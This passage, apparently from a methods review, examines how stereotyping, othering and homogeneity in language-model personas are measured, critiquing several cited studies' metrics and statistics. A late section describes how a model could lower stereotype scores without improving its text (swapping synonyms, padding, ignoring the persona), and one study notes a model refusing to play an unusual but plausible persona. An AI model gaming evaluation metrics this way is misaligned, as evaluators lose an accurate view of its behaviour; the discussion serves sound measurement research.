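The ratio follows from a theory of how people form stereotypes, which Bordalo and colleagues published in 2016. On this "kernel of truth" account, a stereotype exaggerates a real difference because people give too much weight to a group's most distinctive traits, even uncommon ones. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. Red hair is memorable because it is more than five times as common in this group, even though most of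 the group don't have it.

In the formula that Jeoung and colleagues take from Bordalo, the believed value for the first group is

*m*₁ = (1 + *γ*) × *r*₁ − *γ* × *r*₂

This is the real value plus *γ* times the real gap, so *γ* is 0 for an accurate belief and positive for an exaggerated one. If the same *γ* applies to the second group, its value moves equally far in the other direction, and the believed gap is 1 + 2*γ* times the real one. In the example above, the ratio of 8 gives a *γ* of 3.5, and the believed values are 4.5 × 55 − 3.5 × 45 = 90 and 4.5 × 45 − 3.5 × 55 = 10.

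The two groups may not share a *γ*. If the model's figures were 90% and 45%, it would have exaggerated the first group and described the second correctly. The ratio would be 4.5, the same as if it had pushed both groups outwards by 17.5 points. A study of othering should therefore also report each group's *γ*, because it is meant to detect cases where a model describes the default group accurately and exaggerates the minority. It should report the original figures too, because a model that put the groups at 30% and 20% would have a perfect ratio of 1 but get both wrong.

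Jeoung and colleagues applied the theory to American political parties. They used ten questions from a national election survey, in most of which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 7, and a questionnaire on moral values that 919 people answered. They took the average answers of Democrats and Republicans as the real values, and had six models, including GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, estimate where each party stood.

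On the election questions, the models exaggerated the parties' positions compared with the voters' own answers. The wording could explain part of this, since voters placed themselves and the models placed "the Republican Party", whose leaders may be more extreme than its supporters. But the survey had also asked people to place the parties, and the models exaggerated more than those people did. Warning a model about this kind of error, or asking it to revise its answer or give reasons, could reduce the exaggeration without eliminating it.

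These models estimated a party's position rather than writing as its members. *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, the 2026 study of simulated countries described earlier, comes closer to measuring personas. A score of 100% in that study corresponds to a ratio of 1.

### When the real gap is near zero

The ratio becomes unstable as the real gap shrinks. If real groups differ by 1 point and simulated ones by 10, the ratio is 10, although the model is only 9 points off. If the real groups don't differ, the ratio is undefined. The kernel-of-truth formula then predicts no simulated gap for any value of *γ*, so any gap the model produces must have another source. That source could be a stereotype with no basis in the group's answers. A study of exaggeration would miss it if it dropped the questions on which the real groups don't differ.

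Sampling error makes this worse. With 1,000 respondents in each group and agreement near 50%, a measured gap has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. A real gap measured at 10 points could be anywhere from 5.6 to 14.4, so the ratio of 8 could be from about 5.6 to 14. A gap measured at 1 point could be zero or reversed.

Averaging the ratio of simulated to real gaps over many questions gives the least reliable ratios the most influence. Suppose the real gaps on two questions are 1 and 40 percentage points, and the simulated gaps are 10 and 40. The ratios are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. Dividing the total simulated gap by the total real gap gives 50 / 41, or about 1.2, which describes the model much better. For questions where the real gap is within the margin of error, a researcher can report the simulated gap minus the real one in percentage points.

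The same calculation works for text if a researcher counts the share of answers that mention a given topic. Suppose 12% of Black participants and 4% of White participants mention their heritage, compared with 60% and 4% of the corresponding generated personas. The real gap is 8 percentage points and the simulated gap is 56, so the ratio is 7. The fairness of this comparison depends on the prompts that the people and the model received.

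## Measuring variation within a group

A model can reproduce the real gap between two groups and still portray every member of each group as the same person. Detecting this requires comparing a group's texts with one another. Marked words, the individuation score and the exaggeration score don't make that comparison.

### Distance and spread

Suppose a model writes 100 introductions as accountants, 100 as farmers and 100 as "a person". Every accountant is a careful man who loves spreadsheets. The farmers include a dairy farmer in debt, a student who inherited an orchard and a widow who grows tulips. A researcher converts the texts into embeddings and defines the distance between two texts as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Averaging this over every pair of texts from the same group gives the mean pairwise distance:

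*D* = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs / number of pairs

With 100 texts, there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose *D* is 0.12 for the accountants, 0.34 for the farmers and 0.30 for "a person". The accountant texts vary far less than the farmer texts, but both groups can be equally far from the default.

To check this, the researcher has to compare the groups' average embeddings. If *C* is the average distance between a persona's text and a default text, *D*₀ is the default's own spread, and every embedding has a length of 1, then the squared distance between the two averages is

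*G* = 2*C* − *D* − *D*₀

| Group | Spread, *D* | Average distance to default texts, *C* | Squared distance between averages, *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Farmers | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

A researcher who used only *C* would conclude that the farmers were further from the default, when their texts are only more scattered. The individuation score would probably rank the accountants higher because their texts vary less.

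### What can inflate each measure

Mean pairwise distance rises with any kind of variety, including nonsense. If 10 of the 100 accountants' texts were gibberish, each at a distance of 1 from every other text, *D* would rise from 0.12 to about 0.29. Off-topic answers and occasional refusals can have the same effect. The average also hides clusters. If half the farmers' texts followed one template and half another, with a distance of 0.02 within each template and 0.66 between them, *D* would still be about 0.34, even though the model had produced only two distinct portrayals of farmers.

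Lexical diversity is the share of words, or short sequences of words, that are distinct. It needs no embedding model, but it rises when a model replaces "crown" with "tiara", even though the image is unchanged. Misspellings and random strings also raise it, and it falls as texts get longer because common words recur.

For survey answers, a researcher can divide the variance of the model's answers by the variance of people's answers. The natural target is 1, but very different sets of answers can give a ratio of 1, as in this invented example.

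| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Model | 15% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 15% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It would be 5 if all the options were equally popular and 1 if everybody chose the same one. From it we can see that the model's answers have the right variance only because some of them are at the extremes. Wang and colleagues found a similarly narrow range in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which tended to use only three of the five options in 100 responses.

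### Are some groups portrayed more uniformly?

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 for the same bias. They asked it for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, such as biographies and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, 52,000 in all, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair from the same prompt.

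Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the difference between women and men was only 0.037. If the similarities were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans about 59% of the time, and the figure for women and men would be 51%.

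The reported standard errors are implausibly small, at 0.00065 for the racial differences. Each text belongs to 499 pairs, so the 13 million similarities contain much less information than 13 million independent measurements would. Resampling whole texts would give more realistic standard errors.

Lee and colleagues found that texts about minorities mentioned hardship more often, but this explained only part of the racial gap. The gap remained when they compared only texts about hardship and when they compared only texts about other subjects.

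Similarity scores can also miss a shared theme. In the most similar pair of stories about African American men, both heroes live "in a world divided by prejudice". In the least similar pair, one man feels the weight of history and the other wakes up in a world where colour no longer matters. A reader might well say that the stories in the second pair are both about race too.

### Prompts, settings and embedding models

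The racial result held with all seven embedding methods that Lee and colleagues tried, but the gender result was less stable. Among both Asian and White Americans, texts about women were more alike with some embedding models and less alike with others.

*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports five studies that didn't use embeddings. GPT-4 completed prompts about 18 features of situations with a single word or expression, and the researchers measured the probability that two randomly chosen completions would differ. Homogeneity bias varied greatly with the feature and the wording of the prompt, which suggests that earlier findings may partly reflect the embedding models. But the studies also replaced whole texts with single words or expressions, so they can't separate the effect of the new measure from the effect of the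 shorter responses. Applying several measures to the same texts would be a better test.

Sampling settings are another possible cause. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words, and top *p* limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to *p*. In *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, Lee (2025) varied both settings in GPT-4o mini. At each setting, the model wrote fifty 50-word stories about each of 60 computer-generated faces.

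Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, by at least 0.052 standard deviations. At 2, the highest setting, stories about White people were more alike, by 0.057. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at every temperature, by at least 0.26. Both differences also appeared at all five values of top *p*.

The reversal at a temperature of 2 may have little to do with race. Similarity fell in all four groups as the temperature rose to 1.5, then increased at 2, although the output should have become more random. Models often produce gibberish at such high temperatures, and an embedding model may produce similar embeddings for different pieces of gibberish.

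The larger problem is that the two studies disagree about whether the gap is bigger for race or for gender. In the 2024 study, the gaps for race were five to nine times the gap for gender, while in the 2025 study gender usually had the larger effect. The model, the length of the texts and the use of faces instead of labels all changed between the studies, so any of them could explain the disagreement. The evidence supports a tendency to portray some marginalised groups more uniformly, which also appeared in the self-descriptions that Lutz and colleagues collected. However, the size of this tendency depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

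### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

A single average can't show whether a group of personas is varied or just repeats two templates. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three measures. It treats each persona's answers to a questionnaire as a point in space, with one dimension per question, and compares the cloud of personas with a cloud of real people.

Coverage measures how much of the human distribution the personas reach. The researcher draws a sphere around each person, just large enough to include that person's *k* nearest human neighbours, and calculates the share of spheres that contain at least one persona. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one question, and *k* is 1. If every persona scores 3, the spheres around 2, 3 and 4 contain a persona, so coverage is 0.6 even though the personas don't vary.

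Uniformity measures how evenly the personas are spread. The researcher picks random points in the region the personas occupy and measures the distance from each point to the nearest persona, then measures the distance from each persona in a sample to its nearest neighbour. The score, *H*, is the sum of the first set of distances divided by the sum of both sets. If both sets average 3, *H* is 0.5, as expected for randomly scattered points. If the personas form tight clusters, the averages might be 4 and 1, which gives 0.8. A higher *H* means a less even spread.

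Complexity estimates how many independent ways the personas vary near any given point. If *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours, it is

−1 / average of log(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ)

where the average covers all the neighbours except the furthest. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give about 1, which is typical of points along a line. Neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7, because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance when there are more directions to move in.

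Xiao and colleagues built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, religion, hobbies and five personality traits. Eight models took on each persona to answer a 44-item personality questionnaire, judge 131 moral dilemmas and then write three self-introductions. The human answers came from 2,058 Americans who took the same questionnaire. The last two columns of the table compare each persona's personality scores with the trait levels in its prompt.

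| Population | Coverage | Complexity | *H* | Effective options | Correlation with assigned traits | High–low gap, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
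| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model matches people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B covers most of the range of human responses, but with half the complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas are varied and evenly spread, but almost none of them resemble a real respondent. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the midpoint for 83.7% of its answers. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage or complexity.

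Human coverage is 1.00 by definition, because every sphere contains other people. A fresh sample of 1,144 people would miss some spheres by chance. If *k* were 5, it would cover about 89% of the spheres, so Qwen3-4B's 0.80 may be closer to a realistic maximum than a comparison with 1.00 suggests.

Some of the clustering may also come from the prompts. Each of the five personality traits was low, neutral or high, which allows only 243 combinations. A model that used nothing else in the profile would produce at most 243 clusters of answers, varying along about five dimensions. Seven of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the models ignored most of the other attributes, as Xiao and colleagues argue, but the personas also had less room to vary than the people did.

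### Following the traits too closely

Researchers often judge a simulation by whether its personas express their assigned traits. Xiao and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Extraverts who average 3.2 and introverts who average 2.8 on a 1-to-5 scale can produce the same correlation as extraverts at 5 and introverts at 1. Xiao and colleagues therefore also report *d*, the gap between the averages of the high-trait and low-trait personas divided by the standard deviation within each level.

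Every model with a correlation above 0.9 had a *d* above 6. Xiao and colleagues argue that the easiest way for a model to keep "high" personas above "low" ones is to push them to opposite ends of the scale, so a model can earn a high fidelity score by exaggerating.

They compare these gaps with differences between human groups, where *d* is usually 0.1 to 0.5 and 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh, because the researchers assigned the personas opposite personalities. Sorting real people into equal thirds by their own extraversion scores would give a rank correlation of about 0.94 and a *d* of about 4.1, if the scores followed a bell curve. Qwen3-32B has the same correlation but a *d* of 13.7, so the argument still holds under the fairer comparison, at least for the models with the largest gaps.

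A wider gap between trait levels raises *d*, and so does less variation among personas at the same level. The largest possible gap on this scale is 4 points, so a *d* of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of no more than about 0.29. Personas with the same trait level must therefore have given nearly the same answers. This loss of variation could matter as much as the distance between levels, and publishing the gap and the standard deviation separately would show how much each contributes.

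Following the traits less closely did not increase coverage either. MiniMax-M2-Her had both the lowest correlation and the lowest coverage. Further training on role-play also narrowed the population. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers trained on literary characters, had a coverage of 0.16, compared with 0.47 for the original model.

### Dilemmas and self-introductions

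The ranking of models changed with the task. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used the answer scale most widely, with 4.27 effective options, while Qwen3-4B used only 1.20 and gave all 1,144 personas the same answer to 17 dilemmas. This task had no human comparison, so the wider range could reflect varied views or random answers.

A persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral answers. Xiao and colleagues describe the variation as tracking coarse demographic categories on the project page for an earlier version of the paper, but this result doesn't support that description. However, the model was prompted to judge each dilemma as an "impartial, third-person observer", which may have weakened the influence of politics.

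Each persona wrote three self-introductions, so random variety can be checked directly. If one persona's three texts differ as much as texts by different personas do, the variation is noise. Averaged over seven features such as length and vocabulary, differences between personas accounted for 51% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's texts, but 13.6% of those texts opened with the same template. For MiniMax-M2-Her, whose introductions had the highest complexity, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation.

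Xiao and colleagues also searched for keywords and found that introductions mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and its social class 23% of the time. The gender figure is doubtful because the keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, and those for nonbinary people include "they". If the program searched for strings of letters, as the trailing spaces suggest, it would count "the" as a mention of being male.

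A model can also reduce variety by refusing to play unusual members of a group, which leaves only the typical ones. HER-32B declined to play an accountant with high neuroticism and low agreeableness, partly because such a personality might not suit the job. The researchers had deliberately kept unusual but possible people like this one.

### Spread in newer models

The models in *The Chameleon's Limit* are mostly small, and none is a general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested more recent commercial models. They gave 473 adults personality questionnaires and two tests of four trick questions each. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The answer is none, because a hole is empty, but many people answer 27 cubic feet. The researchers then gave the same tests to simulated people,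 whose prompts specified their personalities and how readily they questioned their first instinct.

The simulated answers to the questionnaires were fairly close to the human ones, but the models erred in two opposite ways on the trick questions. All the personas that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played got full marks, so their variance was zero. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro made mistakes, and their variance was higher than people's. On the newer of the two tests, 49% to 82% of their personas got full marks and most of the rest scored 0 or 1. Among people, 8% got full marks and 69% scored between 1 and 3. Judged by a variance ratio alone, these three models would seem more diverse than people, even though their personas mostly scored at the two extremes.

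Adding detail to personas may not increase their spread. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between personas in a model's internal representations instead of its texts. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 for personas with only an age and a gender to 5.90 for those with the most detailed profiles (one figure caption gives 5.41). The remaining differences did not match human ones either. When GPT-4o rated how likeable websites were, the groups that disagreed most in reality tended to disagree less in the simulation, with a correlation of −0.37.

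### Distance against spread

Combining distance from the default with spread within the group gives four possibilities. "High" and "low" are relative to texts that group members wrote for the same prompt.

| | Low spread | High spread |
|---|---|---|
| **High distance** | One unusual character, repeated | Many different people, all unlike the default |
| **Low distance** | The default person, repeated | Ordinary variety |

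High distance with low spread is caricature if the distance comes from exaggerating traits that really distinguish the group. The model's accountants would be an example if real accountants were a little more careful than other people and much more varied than the simulated ones.

Texts with high distance and high spread may exaggerate the group as a whole, and some may be caricatures, but they still portray its members as different from one another. Low distance with low spread is flattening without othering, as when a model gives every accountant the same bland introduction that it gives "a person". Low distance with high spread is the best result if real members of the group also differ little from other people, although a model that ignored the label would produce it too.

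Perkins's definition doesn't require low variation within a group, because it covers only individuals. A model that writes the same character repeatedly in effect treats the whole group as one individual.

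## Checking whether the measures are valid

Researchers can't measure caricature or othering directly, so they count words or compare embeddings and assume that the result tracks what they care about. Psychologists, who face the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, call the quality they want to measure a construct. A score is reliable if it stays the same when the thing it measures hasn't changed, and it has construct validity if it measures the construct and not something else. The number of letters in a self-description is reliable, since every recount gives the same total, but it isn't a valid measure of caricature.

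Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). In the same year, Blodgett and colleagues applied them in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* to four datasets for testing language models for stereotypes, and found that it was often unclear what the datasets were supposed to measure.

### Repeated runs

Language models vary their answers, so a researcher should first repeat the whole measurement. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stereotypically Yours*, an audit of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They built 300 personas from five racial groups, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. Three models then each answered a psychological questionnaire on aggression and another on submissive behaviour, three times as each persona.

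The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs.

| Model | Questionnaire | One run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | Aggression | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Ministral-14B | Aggression | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Ministral-14B | Submissiveness | 0.83 | 0.93 |
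| Qwen 3.5-9B | Aggression | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | Submissiveness | 0.56 | 0.79 |

If one run has reliability *r*, the average of *k* runs has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With an *r* of 0.33, averaging three runs gives a reliability of 0.60, and it would take nine runs to pass 0.80. A single answer from Qwen about how aggressive a particular persona is would mostly reflect random variation between runs.

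Comparisons between groups are more stable, because averaging over the 60 personas in each racial group cancels much of the noise. When Wang and colleagues analysed each run separately, the same racial differences in aggression were significant every time. The sizes of those differences were less stable, and one changed by 0.52 standard deviations between runs. The audit is therefore better evidence of which groups a model treats differently than of how large the differences are.

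### Another embedding model, another language model

Changing the embedding model while keeping the texts the same tests the measure itself. The broad pattern of individuation scores in *CoMPosT* stayed the same with a second embedding model, but that model came from the same family as the first. Lee and colleagues tried seven embedding methods and found that some gender differences changed direction. A convincing check would therefore use embedding models with different designs and training data.

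Changing the language model is a different kind of test, because models write differently and a measure that works properly may give them different scores. For the same reason, a finding about one model can't be generalized to all language models. In the companion audit, Asian men scored about 10 points lower on aggression than White men when GPT-5-nano played them and about 9 points higher when Ministral-14B did, on a scale from 29 to 145.

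The audit also shows why a study should publish the default group's own score. The predicted aggression scores below are averaged over gender, income and age.

| Persona | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 |
| Difference | 6.4 | 31.9 | 12.7 |

The difference between Indigenous and White personas is five times as large for Ministral as for GPT-5-nano, but the two models' Indigenous personas are only 5 points apart. Most of the contrast comes from Ministral's White personas, which are unusually calm.

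Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested more systematically whether results carry over. They changed one of 57 persona attributes at a time and recorded how far a model's preference between two answers moved. They worked out how training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect in one model, and used that pattern to predict the effects in another. Even after they adjusted the pattern's overall strength, it predicted less accurately than multiplying every effect by the same number in 40 of 42 transfers. Rewording the prompt also made old patterns less useful, and relearning them improved predictions in all six pairs of models.

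This result comes from small open models choosing between two answers, so it may not extend to measures that apply word lists or embeddings to free text. It is still a good reason to repeat a measurement after changing the model or the wording.

### When measures should agree

Two measures of the same construct should give similar results, as the three ways of ranking words in *Marked Personas* mostly did. In Lutz and colleagues' study, the word counts and the classifier ranked groups in opposite orders, but they used different comparison points, so they were not really measuring the same construct.

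High agreement can also be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues reworded their prompts, the new patterns of effects correlated with the old ones at 0.97 to 0.99. Most of that similarity came from an average that all the attributes shared, and removing it lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. Similarly, marked words and exaggeration scores might rise together across personas only because the text for some personas repeats the persona's label more often.

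Measures of different constructs should be able to vary independently. In the companion audit, lower-income personas scored higher than middle-income ones on both aggression and submissiveness in all three models. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the models attribute low status to these personas. Another possible explanation is yes-saying, a tendency to agree with any questionnaire item. One aggression item reads "I tell my friends openly when I disagree with them", and one submissiveness item reads "I am not able to tell my friends when I am angry with them". They describe nearly opposite people, but agreeing with both raises both scores.

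Yes-saying would raise scores on both questionnaires, so it can't explain why women scored as less aggressive and more submissive than men. But in Ministral-14B, men from every other racial group scored higher than White men on both, so yes-saying could explain some of that model's racial differences. Reversing the wording of half the items would separate yes-saying from differences in how the model portrays each group.

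### Texts with a known answer

A measure should also give the right result on texts that people have deliberately written with or without caricature. Suppose people write four sets of 100 comments on how to read guitar music, and a researcher scores each set as if a nonbinary persona had written it. Given how the measures work, the results should look roughly like this.

| Comments | Marked words | Individuation | Exaggeration |
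|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of gender instead of chords | "identity", "norms" | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Clear advice after "As a nonbinary guitarist" | "nonbinary" | Near 1 | A little above 0 |
| Clear advice with no mention of gender | Hardly any | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Remarks about the weather | "rain", "cloudy" | Near 1 | Near the middle |

Only the first set is a caricature, and no single column reliably identifies it. The exaggeration score comes closest, but it might be higher for text about the weather than for a mild caricature. The researcher could then mix the first and third sets in different proportions and check that the score rises steadily with the share of caricatures.

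Personas that people have already called caricatures can serve as test cases. In 2023 Meta launched an AI profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about Kwanzaa, collard greens and fried chicken. After the profile went viral in 2025, people called it a caricature and Meta shut it down. A useful measure should score Liv's text well above most texts in which real people mention the same holidays and dishes.

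Shuffling the persona labels at random provides another known answer, because a measure that compares personas should then find no difference. But this check can miss a problem. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had language models play eight types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a technophobe, in conversations with customer-service bots. They measured how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas. They took 0.5 to mean that the personas were indistinguishable, and got about 0.5 when they shuffled the labels. Yet Google's Gemini and Gemma models mostly scored between 0.40 and 0.43, which should be impossible if 0.5 is the minimum.

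The design probably explains this. With each bot, every persona went through the same five scenarios once. Two conversations by the same persona therefore always came from different scenarios, while a fifth of the pairs by different personas shared a scenario, along with details such as the customer's name. Suppose that persona makes no difference and that two conversations from the same scenario are always more alike than two from different scenarios. Same-persona pairs would then be more alike in half of their comparisons with the four fifths of different-persona pairs that don't share a scenario, and in none of their comparisons with the fifth that do, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

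Shuffling labels across all conversations hid the floor, because it put conversations from the same scenario under one label. Shuffling only within each scenario would have revealed a floor of about 0.40. The main comparison, between two ways of describing the same personas, still holds because both have the same floor.

### What readers see

Asking readers whether a text exaggerates is the most direct test of an exaggeration score, but readers' ratings need checking too. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, 54 people rated the generated and human-made personas on a seven-point scale, and they rated the generated ones as more stereotypical (*p* = 0.03). This was the study's weakest significant result. With ten comparisons, it would remain significant after a correction for the false discovery rate but not after the stricter Bonferroni correction.

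The order of the questions could also have influenced the ratings. Participants first judged whether a person or an AI had written each persona, and several took stereotypes as a sign of AI. One wrongly attributed a human-made persona to AI because it seemed "too stereotypical". Participants who had just decided that an AI wrote a persona might therefore have rated it as more stereotypical.

The stereotypes were mostly about work, because the prompt to GPT-4o didn't name a social group. All ten generated personas had office jobs, and one digital marketer spent her free time reading about marketing. The human-made personas also contained stereotypes, such as a retired secretary of 72 who bakes, gardens and fears computers. Believability ratings hardly differed between the two sets (*p* = 0.96), which supports the warning in *CoMPosT* that a text can be both believable and stereotyped.

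Wang and colleagues then interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Participants chose a race and gender for a companion and talked to two versions of it, without knowing how the versions differed. The researchers had told one version to bring up its race naturally and told the other that it had no race and must not imply one. A large majority of participants preferred the version without a race. Some thought it portrayed their chosen race better. The screen displayed that race throughout the conversation, so they may have read it into the text.

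Participants disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypical, and some held views that were hard to reconcile. One Black man thought AI should not contain stereotypes at all, but he found the version that mentioned race accurate and complained when a Black companion didn't stand up for itself. An Asian woman called the explicit mentions of race "forced", but also disliked that the other version made no attempt to be culturally distinctive. Another participant expected only small differences, such as certain foods or sports.

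Twelve participants are too few to show how common each view is, and none of the Black participants were women. The conversations were also atypical, because the researchers had participants open with questions adapted from the two questionnaires, such as whether the companion would resort to violence to protect its rights. They did this after finding that race hardly came up in everyday scenarios, such as meeting at a party.

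These results suggest that researchers should compare the scores with ratings from members of the portrayed group. The raters should not see the persona's label, and should say separately whether a text is exaggerated, whether it is accurate and whether it is harmful. Researchers should compare texts for the same persona and topic, because differences between topics alone could produce a correlation between scores and ratings. About 85 texts would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

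Noise in the score and the ratings limits how strongly the two can be expected to correlate. The maximum is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.60 for the score and 0.79 for the ratings, the expected correlation could not exceed 0.69, even if both measured exactly the same thing.

Cheng and colleagues suggest human evaluation for future work. Konnelly and colleagues compared their scores with the preferences of in-house annotators on a small scale. The scores generally agreed with the annotators about the largest differences, with some exceptions for smaller ones. Neither study establishes that members of a group would recognise text with a high exaggeration score as a caricature of themselves.

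### What word and embedding measures miss

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues conclude that their method meets four of five criteria from an earlier comparison of stereotype measures. It fails the exhaustiveness criterion because it only finds patterns in one set of texts.

Even within those texts, word counts don't record who does what. "The nurse reassured the engineer" and "The engineer reassured the nurse" contain the same words, and an embedding model will probably treat them as similar. A program that identifies grammatical subjects and objects could count how often a group's characters make decisions and how often others make decisions for them. It could not detect a plot in which a disabled character exists only to teach someone else a lesson.

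Omissions, such as a model never giving its older characters a job, are hard to detect because they leave no words to count. Words that are significantly more frequent for the default group can hint at what is missing for another group, as when Black students received fewer comments about "evidence" in the study by Tan and colleagues. This comparison doesn't help when an omission is common to every group.

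Irony reverses the meaning of a sentence without changing its words. A Middle Eastern persona who jokes that of course she rode to work on a camel is mocking a stereotype, but a word-list measure still counts "camel" as stereotyping.

A word test would flag dialect whether the model used it well or badly. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which speakers of African American English preferred a chatbot that used Standard American English, and participants called chatbots that imitated their group's speech "unnatural" and "a mockery". A model that replaced all dialect with standard English would score better on this test, although some readers might object that it had erased how people speak.

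Frequencies also don't show whether a model uses a feature naturally. Konnelly and colleagues described the same simulated customers in two ways, with adjectives and example phrases or with target rates for features such as hedging, politeness and filler words. Target rates raised the rank correlation between specified and actual rates from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5. But some models met the targets mechanically, with polite customers repeating "Thank you so much!" and hesitant ones putting "um" at the start of their sentences.

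### Lowering a score without improving the text

A model can lower its lexicon score by avoiding the listed words. Marked Words is harder to evade because researchers rebuild the list for each model. If a model replaces "crown" with "tiara", "tiara" becomes a marked word. But a model can still avoid detection by varying its vocabulary.

In the earlier invented example, "heritage" occurred 40 times in the marked text and 8 times in the unmarked text, which gave a *z* of 3.7. If the model instead spread the idea evenly over "heritage", "ancestry", "roots", "lineage" and "forebears", each word would occur 8 times in the marked text and once or twice in the unmarked text. With the prior divided equally among the five words, every *z* would be between 1.5 and 1.9, so none would pass the cut-off of 1.96. The model would still mention ancestry five times as often for the marked group. Counting synonyms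 together would detect this difference.

Padding can lower an exaggeration score. The nonbinary guitarist's toy comment, with an embedding of 3 for guitar playing and 4 for gender, scored 0.60. If the model adds several sentences about chords, the embedding might become (9, 4), and the score would drop to 0.25 even though every remark about gender is still there. The longer comment is better for a reader who wanted to know about chords, but not for one who objects to the remarks about gender.

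The easiest way for a model to get perfect scores is to ignore the persona. Its texts would then be the same for every group, with hardly any marked words, an individuation score of about 0.5 and an exaggeration score of about 0. Readers might not object, because most of the interviewees preferred the companion without a race.

Models can also improve on only the differences that people commonly test. GPT-5-nano rated Black, Hispanic and Indigenous men about as aggressive as White men, but rated lower-income personas 13 points more aggressive than middle-income ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI specifically targeted race, although they have no direct evidence. Testing some groups and traits that developers are unlikely to have trained for would make such gaps easier to find.

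Rewarding a model for responding strongly to the persona would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared human survey answers with those of models before and after training, and found that choosing the more responsive version could make the answers match less well. Adjusting the models' confidence in their answers removed most of the added mismatch, but the models still put some groups in the wrong order. A better safeguard is to include survey questions on which real groups differ, because a model that ignores the persona will have a gap ratio near 0 on these questions.

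### Language models as judges

A language model can respond to irony and plot, so it might catch what word counts miss. Lutz and colleagues' model judge was reliable at detecting refusals, but recognising a character is harder. Konnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best models identified the role being played about 69% of the time, while people did so about 91% of the time. Newer models may do better, and identifying a role is a different task from detecting a stereotype.

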